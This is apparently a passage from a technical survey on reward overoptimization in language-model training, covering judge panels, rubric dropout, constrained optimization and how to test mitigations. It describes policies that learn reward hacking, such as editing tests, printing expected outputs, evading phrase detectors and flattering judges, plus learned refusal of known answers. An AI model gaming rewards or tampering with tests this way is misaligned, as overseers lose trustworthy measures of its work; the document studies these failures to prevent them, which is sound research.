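The judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026) studied these errors in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point. All the runs described here used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.2.

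With its default threshold, one judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore made each judge strict enough to accept only 35 percent of answers. As a result, most judges rejected some answers they rated at least 97 percent likely to be correct.

The strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the policies refused to name most of the former-state capitals they could name before, even though none of the test questions had appeared in training.

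| Reward | Known capitals refused by Qwen | Known capitals refused by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet as judge | 0% | 0% |
| Judge shown the reference answer | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own vote | 9% | 11% |
| Four strict judges, used separately | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority of five strict judges | 85% | 95% |

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know," the policies trained by single strict judges correctly answered at least 90 percent of the questions they had refused, so they had not lost their knowledge of the capitals. But the refusals lowered true reward, which fell from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100 on one dataset when the Llama model was trained against the strict Qwen judge. False rejections usually slow learning, but here they trained the model to refuse, because "I don't know" earned a higher reward than a rejected answer.

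### The twelve decisive answers

The training set had 750 questions, and each model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states. To test whether the verdicts on these 12 answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only those verdicts. When they accepted all 12 answers, the Llama model refused to answer 31 percent of the test questions about former-state capitals. Rejecting four raised this to 85 percent, and rejecting all 12 raised it to 97 percent. For the Qwen model, the figures were 15, 41 and 76 percent.

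The effect didn't depend on a very strict judge, because it also appeared in another test where the reward accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The Llama model refused 5 percent of the capitals when Yue and Vance accepted the 12 answers and 90 percent when they rejected them. The two versions said "I don't know" about equally often overall, so the usual abstention rate would not have shown the difference.

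Errors about single answers spread much less. When a policy gave a wrong answer to a training question, the judge that had trained it accepted the answer 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. This fits the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, where errors common to many problems did more harm than errors specific to one. A panel can therefore have a low average error rate and still make the most harmful errors.

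The five-judge majority was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 decisive answers. The judges' errors were too similar for a majority vote to remove. When one of the four judges that Yue and Vance compared most closely rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time.

An explicit disagreement penalty, which they didn't test, could make the refusals worse. If three of five judges accept an answer, its average reward is 0.6, more than the 0.5 for saying "I don't know." The variance is 0.24, so a penalty weight of 0.5 would reduce the reward to 0.48, and refusing would earn more.

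The panel's higher accuracy might still be useful with a looser threshold. When Yue and Vance adjusted the panel to accept as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges did, it rejected two of the 12 answers for the Qwen model and four for the Llama model, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They didn't train with this version. Judging by the earlier experiment, four rejections might be too many for the Llama model.

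### Letting the policy vote

Yue and Vance also tried a reward with no judge. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer earned the reward. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned it. Across six combinations of model and dataset, this did almost as well as training with the answer key, scoring 0.2 points lower on average. The 95 percent interval ran from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher.

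The votes measure the model's own confidence, so they don't add an outside judge's bias against certain kinds of question. But the method works only when that confidence is informative. On one dataset, the Qwen model's answers were right half the time only when 29 of 32 agreed. The threshold of 20 rewarded too many wrong answers, and the trained model scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed this gap. Developers therefore need some labeled questions to choose the threshold.

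Self-voting suits short answers that a program can compare. It mainly teaches a model when to answer, and it can't correct mistakes that the model makes confidently. Better-informed judges led to somewhat higher average scores than self-voting, by 2.0 points for Claude Sonnet and 3.1 points for a judge shown the reference answer. But the model learned enough from them to correct only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

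### Judges that share a rubric

A rubric can cause different models to miss the same flaws. In the medical comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, three leading models from different developers preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Adding any of them to the training panel would not have fixed this, because the error came from the rubric.

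On a 7-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. In a sample of prompts, about 90 percent of the rubric weight went to things a response should include, and less than 9 percent to avoiding or checking for faults. A longer response could therefore earn more points even if the extra material was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing these weights would solve the problem.

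The judges also made the same kinds of mistakes when applying the rubric, in nearly the same proportions. These included giving full credit for part of a requirement, crediting something the response only implied, and accepting a related claim in place of the required one. Training with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B produced about a seventh as many wrongly credited criteria as training with GPT-4o-mini, but a panel of judges that share these mistakes would probably keep many of them.

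Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the decline without a panel. They measured how much the policy's responses changed when it could see the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy learned what the rubric rewarded. With the weak training judge, it stopped shrinking around when the stronger judges' scores stopped rising, even though the training reward kept increasing. This measure could help developers decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out. Each setting had only one training run.

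### Varying the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* varies the scoring criteria instead of the judges. At each training step, it randomly drops a share of the rubric's criteria from the reward. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge still evaluates the full rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no overhead.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One response leads the others by meeting one extra criterion, perhaps through a superficial trick, while another leads by meeting four extra. If the method drops five criteria at random, the first response loses its lead half the time. The second loses its whole lead only when the method drops all four of its extra criteria, about 2 percent of the time. The trick therefore gets reinforced less often than the broader improvement.

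In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them on separate benchmarks. The table gives the average scores Claude assigned late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
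| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in almost every case but didn't eliminate overoptimization. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. It fell 18.0 points with about 30 percent of criteria dropped and 16.4 points with about 50 percent. The peak scores changed much less, so a developer who can already stop training near the peak would gain less from dropout than the late scores suggest.

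Many rubrics reward the same feature through several similar criteria. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the whole reward for layout is removed half the time. *Rubric Dropout* reports that this raised Claude's scores further at the same dropout rate.

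Varying the criteria can therefore weaken exploits that depend on one or a few criteria, even when every judge would reward them. Adding more judges may not solve that problem. But each dropped criterion eventually returns, and dropout can't add one that the rubric lacks. It also can't correct a bias that all the judges apply to every criterion, such as overrating confident writing. None of these studies compared rubric dropout with a larger panel on the same task, so the results don't show which is better overall.

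### When a panel can help

Separately pretrained reward models have an advantage in RLHF, which is a reason to build panels from different model families. Afrin and Shihab's audit offers weaker evidence for doing so. Two reward models from the same family counted as 1.1 to 1.2 independent judges, and four equally correlated models would count as at most 1.3. The four-model panel, which included two other families, counted as about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab caution that the audit can't establish whether family differences caused the improvement.

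One stronger judge may be a better use of money than several weak ones. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A developer could run about 20 cheap judges for the same money, but if their errors correlated at 0.6, they would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. Whether the stronger judge is the better choice depends on how accurately it scores the policy's responses.

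An exact check adds information that more AI judges may lack, but developers shouldn't just average it with the judges' scores. If four judges accept a wrong answer and the exact check rejects it, the average reward is still 0.8. A reliable check should be able to veto the answer. If the check covers only part of the task, developers can combine it with judges that assess the rest. For reading comprehension, Rentschler and Roberts combined an exact-match reward with a judge's score for faithfulness to the text. Accuracy on a separate faithfulness test rose from 61.8 to 70.4 percent, but average exact-match accuracy on the original tasks fell from 62.1 to 57.0 percent.

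Giving the judge even a few known answers may help. In the math experiments, showing it the correct answer on 10 percent of training prompts kept accuracy stable, and doing so on only 1 percent prevented the collapse with a slight loss of accuracy. This may be because the reward was a log probability, so a judge shown the correct answer could penalize a wrong one very heavily. A 0.01 percent probability of "yes" gives a reward of −9.2, while raising the probability from 90 to 99 percent adds less than 0.1. The training algorithm also didn't divide by the standard deviation, so it preserved this difference. With a reward of 0 or 1, the same effect might require more known answers.

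Giving a judge the reference answer doesn't make it safe by itself. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a judge with the reference answer caused no refusals of known capitals at its normal threshold, but at the strictest threshold the policies also learned to refuse correct answers. Its bias against former states was still smaller than that of judges without the reference. Ackermann and colleagues' small math judge also failed, even though it had the correct answer.

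Exact checks can also make systematic errors. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37 to 39 percent of the answers that a more careful review accepted, because its reference strings were short. Four of six Qwen runs trained with that key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. Developers should examine which correct answers such a check rejects before giving it a veto, because a veto would let those errors override the whole panel.

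## Replacing fixed penalties with constraints

A penalty weight that works early in training may be too weak later, so constrained optimization adjusts the weight to keep a quantity such as length or KL divergence within a limit. This reduces overoptimization only if developers can measure that quantity more reliably than the reward. Token counts are exact, for example, but a limit on an AI judge's safety score is no more reliable than the judge.

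### How the weight adjusts

If $C$ is a batch's average cost and $c$ is the limit, the usual update for the weight, or multiplier, is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-c))$$

Suppose a developer limits answers to an average of 800 tokens and sets the step size $\eta$ to 0.001. If a batch averages 1,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.2. If the next two batches average 900 and 750, λ rises by another 0.1 and then falls by 0.05. λ stays the same when a batch averages exactly 800.

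The size of the length penalty depends on the units of λ. If λ is 0.2 per token, a 1,000-token answer loses 200 points, far more than a 1-point reward for being correct. If λ is 0.2 per 800 tokens, the same answer loses 0.25 points.

A large step size $\eta$ can make the policy swing between answers that are too long and too short. *LACONIC* (2026), which trains language models under a length budget, proves that the updates converge if $\eta$ is at most $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the most that average length can change when λ changes by 1. A step size of 0.001 meets this condition if $\gamma$ is 500 tokens, but not if $\gamma$ is 2,000 tokens, which lowers the limit to 0.0005. The proof assumes that the policy reaches its optimum for each value of λ, but real training updates λ before that happens.

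*CLAUSE* (2025) limits the graph edges, time and tokens that a reasoning system uses, and gives each limit its own multiplier λ. It interprets the settled value of each λ as the reward the policy would gain from a slightly looser limit. Because this reward is the proxy, a high λ for tokens could mean that hard problems need longer answers or that the verifier overrates padding.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

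Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues introduced constraints as a remedy for overoptimization in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They studied rewards with several components, each of which may stop tracking quality at a different point. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations, using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the words matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question.

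They first trained policies on each reward separately, with no KL penalty. True reward rose and then fell in both cases, and they called the turning point a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the results of all ten runs to estimate true reward as a function of the two rewards. The surface's highest point differed from the pair of separate proxy points because the two rewards are correlated. The constrained runs used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

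The best method kept the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding both rewards at their targets. Each reward's weight could range from −1 to 1, so training pushed a reward up when it was below its target and down when it was above. A second version only required the rewards to reach their targets. It did nearly as well, but the intent score kept rising past 0.48. A third version, which maximized the rewards while keeping them below their targets, was less stable and did worse.

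The two better versions outperformed ordinary PPO, even though PPO's fixed weights were the best found in ten runs. The method with exact targets also held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long. It needed accurate targets, since lowering both targets by 10 percent made quality level off too early and raising both by 10 percent brought back overoptimization. Targets from the fitted surface also worked better than those found separately.

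Finding targets this way takes many runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusted the targets within a single run. It evaluated true reward whenever the policy reached a pair of targets, then used the results to choose the next pair. The search got good results with much less training, although one search ended at a pair that was only locally best. The researchers acknowledge that both approaches need access to true reward.

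The experiment's measure of true reward was also artificial. It averaged text-overlap scores with measures of variety and length, and the researchers chose it because it fell when the policy overoptimized either reward. The results therefore show that constraints can work when overoptimization occurs and developers know where it starts, but not that human ratings would improve.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the method with learned reward models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to supply the true reward. The constraint held the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward kept changing, and training was also less stable.

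Suppose, for example, that an exploit scores 3, a good response 2 and a poor one 0, and the limit on average reward is 1.5. A policy that gives good responses three quarters of the time and poor ones otherwise meets the limit exactly, as does a policy that gives exploits half the time and poor responses the other half. The constraint doesn't distinguish between the two policies because it uses the same scores as the reward.

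Dai and colleagues got better results by training the reward model to predict which tokens were plausible given its own training data, then lowering the estimated value of implausible tokens. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons between responses with only plausible tokens, but on only 58.1 percent of comparisons between responses containing implausible tokens. The gold reward kept rising for all three sizes of reward model. This suggests that token plausibility is a better quantity to constrain than the reward itself, although the method doesn't use a constraint with an adjustable weight. Unit tests have no training data, so they have no equivalent measure of plausibility.

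### Safety constraints in direct preference training

Most constrained versions of DPO aim to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average safety score above a minimum. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes the RLHF version, Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and uses PPO with a multiplier, λ. Standard DPO can't adjust λ during training because it never measures the current policy's responses. Its constrained variants usually fix λ before training or change it between runs.

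For a helpfulness reward $r$, a safety score $g$ and a fixed λ, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{\,\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first two factors give the optimal policy for helpfulness alone. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), therefore trains for helpfulness first, then uses the resulting policy as the reference for a second round of training on safety labels. The formula implies a KL coefficient of β/λ in the second round, or 0.05 if β = 0.1 and λ = 2. Fixing λ therefore amounts to choosing a KL coefficient, and developers have to measure safety afterward to learn whether the policy meets the limit. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, SACPO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than Safe RLHF did.

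*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) calculates λ before training. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a helpful but unsafe answer, with $r=1$ and $g=0$, or a safe refusal, with $r=0$ and $g=1$. The developer wants safe responses 80 percent of the time, so the odds of a refusal must be 4 to 1. With β = 0.5, this requires $\lambda=1+0.5\ln 4\approx 1.69$. Ordinary training with the combined reward $r+\lambda g$ then gives the desired policy.

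The calculation depends on accurate safety scores. Suppose 1 percent of the reference policy's responses are unsafe answers that the safety model mistakes for safe ones, so they score 1 on both measures, and the other two responses remain equally common. Recalculating λ still gives a policy with a measured safety rate of 80 percent, but the misclassified answers now make up about 10 percent of responses, and the actual safety rate is 70 percent. With β = 0.25, they make up 42 percent, and the actual rate is 38 percent.

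*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) calculates how statistical errors in estimated scores affect λ. The one-shot paper leaves robustness to imperfect reward and safety models for later work.

Other variants handle λ differently:

- C-DPO, from Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, adjusts λ by what *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls dual gradient descent. It earned much higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method under the same safety constraint.
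- SafeDPO has no multiplier. As *BSO* (2026) describes, it swaps the labels when the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, then adds an extra margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The margin is a heuristic and doesn't come from the constrained objective. *BSO* and *Suan* (2026) are later attempts to improve this kind of training.
- *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* gives every labeled pair its own constraint and multiplier. These constraints aren't about safety, but they rely on the same preference labels as the rest of training.

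These methods mostly balance helpfulness against safety. A safety limit doesn't rule out harmless but repetitive answers, so the policy can still overoptimize the helpfulness reward. Safety scores also tend to come from learned models or labels, as the helpfulness reward does, so there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate. Even if the scores are accurate, a limit on their average can allow unsafe answers to a whole category of prompts. If 4 percent of prompts ask about weapons, a policy could answer all of them unsafely and still be safe 96 percent of the time.

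A limit on KL divergence, measured on newly generated responses, would address overoptimization more directly. HyPO generates these responses and adds their KL divergence to the DPO loss with a fixed weight. A developer could instead raise that weight whenever the divergence exceeded, say, 30 nats and lower it otherwise. None of these studies tested such a limit, and choosing it would still require measurements of true reward.

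### Counting costs in verifiable-reward training

Programs can count tokens, tool calls and running time exactly, so constraints on them carry over easily to verifiable-reward training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) limits how often an agent exceeds each budget, rather than its average use, and gives each budget its own multiplier. If the allowed rate is 5 percent and an agent exceeds one budget 12 percent of the time, only that budget's multiplier rises. An average limit of 800 tokens would allow half the answers to use 1,400 tokens if the other half used 200.

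If every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier λ, as it does the weight of a fixed length penalty. Raising λ then doesn't make the answers shorten any faster during training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents* omits this division, along with GRPO's division by length, because both change the gradient of the constrained objective. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) combines GRPO with normalized multipliers, so that one constraint can dominate an update when necessary without destabilizing training.

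An exact count is a better measurement than a faulty verifier's verdict, but constraining it only limits the quantity being counted. A length limit stops padding but still allows a program that prints the expected outputs without computing them, which may well be shorter than a real solution.

A formula that looks like a constraint may be a fixed penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a constrained problem but keeps its multipliers fixed, so the penalty weight does not rise when the policy exceeds the intended limit. The paper acknowledges that this is reward shaping.

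*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) tested fixed penalties on multiple-choice medical questions. The policy had to put its reasoning in a marked section before answering, and a correct answer in the right format earned 1 point. One penalty, weighted 0.5, applied when the reasoning section resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is." The other, weighted 0.3, applied when too much text came before that section.

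The experiment used two 3-billion-parameter models, trained on 1,000 questions and tested on 200 questions from the same dataset and 200 from another. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the rate of format violations.

| Model | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 41%, 3% | 18%, 30% |
| Llama, without penalties | 41%, 11% | 20%, 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42%, 6% | 15%, 36% |
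| Qwen, before training | 10%, 60% | 12%, 57% |
| Qwen, without penalties | 34%, 23% | 19%, 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40%, 5% | 19%, 20% |

The penalties reduced violations on familiar questions, but on the other dataset the Llama model did worse on both measures. The same rules set the penalties and detected the violations, so a policy could avoid both the penalty and detection by revealing the answer in unusual wording. A separate comparison found violations in 13 percent of responses without the penalties and 2 percent with them. Nearly all of these violations were misplaced text, so the comparison provides little evidence about the penalty for revealing answers early.

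The fixed weights also leave some violations worthwhile. If the reasoning section has a similarity of 0.8 to a listed phrase, a correct answer loses 0.4 points but still scores 0.6, more than a wrong answer in the right format. A constraint could raise the weight until violations fell to a chosen rate. This should work for misplaced text, which a program can count. For revealed answers, it would also increase the incentive to evade the phrase detector.

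Test tampering needs different treatment because the acceptable rate is zero. With a limit of 1 percent, λ falls whenever the policy tampers less often than that, and the penalty may disappear. Making the test files read-only is simpler. If that isn't possible, a program can compare the files before and after each attempt and reject any attempt that changed them. These studies don't test a constraint on tampering.

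Developers could also limit the share of accepted responses that an independent audit finds wrong. Unlike most of the other limits, this one directly measures what the verifier misses. Small audits would make λ unstable, though. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, about a quarter of audits of 100 responses will find at least two errors. Averaging over several batches would help. This limit also lacks a direct test, and it may not beat a fixed penalty. In the earlier programming experiment with audits, giving caught exploits a lower reward than ordinary failures was enough to suppress the exploits.

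### Mandatory criteria for AI judges

A rubric can include a mandatory criterion, or veto, which cancels the whole reward if a response fails it. The rubrics in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues had no vetoes and added up weighted criteria, so a response could make up for one failure with credit elsewhere. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 percent of its weight to warning about a dangerous drug interaction. A response that meets every other criterion but omits the warning earns 0.95 without a veto and nothing with one. An adjustable multiplier is less strict than a veto because it controls how often the policy omits the warning but doesn't rule out any particular response.

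If the same judge scores the mandatory criterion, a veto increases the reward for exploiting the judge. Convincing the judge that a missing warning is present gains a full point with the veto, compared with 0.05 points without it. Weak judges often make this kind of mistake. On responses from a model before it was trained with the rubrics, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of medical criteria and 19.8 percent of science criteria, measured against the majority of three stronger judges. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 4.8 and 5.5 percent.

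Wrong rejections also do more harm. If a judge wrongly marks 7 percent of met criteria as failed, and its errors are independent, about 30 percent of responses that meet all five mandatory criteria would lose their reward. Developers should therefore keep the list of mandatory criteria short and reserve it for serious faults.

Mandatory criteria are most useful when a program can check them, such as whether a cited document exists or a required field is present. When a program can't, a developer could use a stronger judge for the mandatory criteria and a cheaper one for the others, or have people review a sample and adjust a multiplier based on the failure rate they find. None of these studies tested whether these arrangements reduce overoptimization. A developer who tries one should compare it with a run that scores the same criteria at their ordinary weights, using evaluators that had no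 part in training.

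## Testing a carried-over mitigation before relying on it

A mitigation has worked only if true reward ends up higher than it would have been without it. A lower proxy score or a smaller KL divergence isn't enough, because either can mean that the policy learned less. A useful test needs a measure of true reward that wasn't used in training, an unmitigated run that overoptimizes, and a comparison that developers plan before they see the results.

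### Choosing a measure of true reward

The measure used to test a mitigation should have different weaknesses from the training reward. If an AI judge supplies the reward, an exact check or human ratings will reveal more than a second, similar judge.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this using CHERRL, a testbed with a known judge bias. One judge scores each response against a rubric, and another adds half a point if the response has an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the total, and the first score alone serves as the true reward. The table gives results for 4-billion-parameter Qwen policies on IFBench, which tests checkable instructions, and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses.

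| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bias toward certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bias toward self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bias toward a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The self-praising policy did worst on IFBench and best on Arena-Hard, possibly because Arena-Hard's judge has similar preferences. A developer who used only Arena-Hard would have missed the damage.

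Even the choice of model used to check claims can change a test's result. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 tasks that require a conclusion the evidence can't support, and 48 answerable controls. One language model writes a rubric for each task, and another writes an answer designed to score well on it. The rubric fails if that answer makes unsupported claims and still scores at least as well as an honest one. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33.3 percent when Claude Opus 5 checked the claims, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't establish which checker was most accurate, so developers should use the same one for every run and compare its judgments with human labels.

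Those labels should include cases that nobody used to tune the checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code-quality judge that matched 80 percent of the reference scores on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent on the full set of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched about 41 percent of the other 39. Engineers had scored only the original 15, and a language model calibrated to their scores had labeled the rest, so the drop could come from overfitting, errors in the model's labels, or both.

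The evaluation software needs checking too. In another of Wahi's tests, a change deleted a judge's rubric, and the software replaced the missing ratings with 3 out of 5. The judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the typical human score. Software should report missing outputs as failures. Wahi also recommends adding a few cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Agents that found stored answers scored 100 percent on one set of contracts, and 68.1 percent without access to those answers.

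### Finding weaknesses before training

Developers can estimate which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies how often the starting policy gives a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying the result by the number of responses per training step gives the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded bad answers of that kind per step. With 256 responses per step, a kind that the policy gives 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A kind that the policy gives 1 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so it is less likely to spread first.

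The test used 36 GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and seven judges. The policy rarely gave such answers naturally, so most runs began by fine-tuning it to give 14 kinds of them at controlled rates. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the kind with the highest exposure emerged first. Ranking the kinds by the judge's error rate alone identified that kind in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them only by how often the policy gave each one identified it in 2.

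All 12 runs used hard problems, where an accepted bad answer is often the only success in its group and so gets a large advantage. A test on easy problems could miss this danger. Fixing one weakness may also not help for long. When the researchers blocked the kind of weakness that had come first in two of the runs, another took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Developers should therefore repeat the estimate after each repair.

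A rubric also needs testing for what it leaves out. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, rubrics generated by eleven language models failed on 8 to 26 percent of 150 tasks. On a harder set of 45 tasks, telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered their failure rates from 36–67 percent to 22–49 percent. Rubrics based on a list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed on that set.

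*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for omissions in rubrics. The same language model, in separate roles, writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, confirms the fault and revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics agreed with known preferences 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best alternative and 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one step.

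They then trained three Qwen policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, although one lead was only 0.1 points. GPT-4.1 judged the policies, and the closely related GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubric criteria, so the two models may share biases. The evidence that repair reduces overoptimization is also indirect, because these comparisons don't track how proxy and true reward change during training.

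### Making sure the baseline fails

A mitigation can look effective on a model that would never have overoptimized. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much overoptimization depends on the model. Its policies solve arithmetic puzzles in code and can edit both the problem and its test. Training rewards passing the test, while an exact check against the original puzzle measures true reward.

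Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions, of which 1.2 percent cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating peaked at 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B. Even an ineffective mitigation would have seemed to work on the Llama model, because that model rarely cheated anyway.

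Lyu and colleagues report that in experiments with CATCH, another coding testbed with deliberate loopholes, when exploitation began depended on the model's initial tendency to exploit and on how hard it was to earn reward. A test should therefore start from the checkpoint that developers plan to train and use a mix of prompts similar to the one planned for training. If the planned task doesn't produce a failing baseline, one could be produced with the method in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which adds exploits that a program can detect to existing environments.

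### Comparing the runs

Developers should tune the baseline as much as the mitigated run, including its learning rate, training length and any existing KL penalty. If runs with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten equally good settings will score about 3 points above average by luck, so a mitigation with ten attempts would have an unfair advantage over an untuned baseline. Developers should then rerun the best setting for each with new random seeds, because the scores used to select them are too high.

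Developers should then compare the true reward of the baseline and mitigated runs at equal training steps and at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the baseline peaks at 60 percent accuracy at step 200 and falls to 40 percent by step 600, while the mitigated run reaches 60 percent at step 600. The mitigated run is 20 points ahead at that step. But if both policies were 8 nats from the reference policy when they reached 60 percent, stopping the baseline at step 200 would have worked as well and taken a third of the steps. If the mitigated run had reached 65 percent at 8 nats, the mitigation would have done more than slow training.

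Equal KL isn't enough to compare runs fairly, as the earlier comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling showed. Recording the original proxy reward for every run also helps, even if a cap or penalty changed the reward used in training. Otherwise, a lower score may only reflect a different scale.

### Fixing the stopping rule

Before training, developers should write down how long to train, how often to save checkpoints, how to choose the final one, and how large an improvement would justify using the mitigation. They should choose the checkpoint using prompts kept separate from the final test.

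The test also has to run long enough to catch late failures. CHERRL produced reward hacking in six of eight settings, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A 300-step test would have missed half of these cases. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, halving a bad answer's exposure roughly doubled the time until it took hold. If the baseline starts to fail at step 150, the mitigated run should therefore continue well past step 300 to show whether the mitigation prevents the failure or only delays it.

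A monitor can trigger an earlier stop, but it needs testing too. CHERRL defines the onset of reward hacking as the point where the gap between proxy and clean scores is large and many high-scoring responses contain the rewarded feature. An AI agent that compared early and late responses, without access to the clean score, detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined training steps separately each missed the hacking in three runs. Since all six runs contained reward hacking, this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would stop a run without hacking.

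### How large a difference must be

GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems used in several experiments above, has 1,319 test questions. At 73 percent accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times0.27}{1319}}\approx0.012$$

or 1.2 points. The difference between two independent scores of this size has a standard error of 1.7 points. The half-point gap between one model's results with and without a KL penalty, in the earlier experiment with a rule-based reward, amounts to about seven questions. Between single runs, a gap that small shows nothing.

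*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question. If two policies differ in correctness on only 10 percent of the questions, the paired comparison lowers the standard error of their difference to about 0.9 points, but a half-point difference is still too small to distinguish from chance.

These figures don't include variation between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points from this source alone. Five seeds per method reduce it to 1.3 points, and 32 reduce it to 0.5. A few seeds can be enough to confirm that a mitigation prevented a collapse, but not that it improved accuracy by 1 point.

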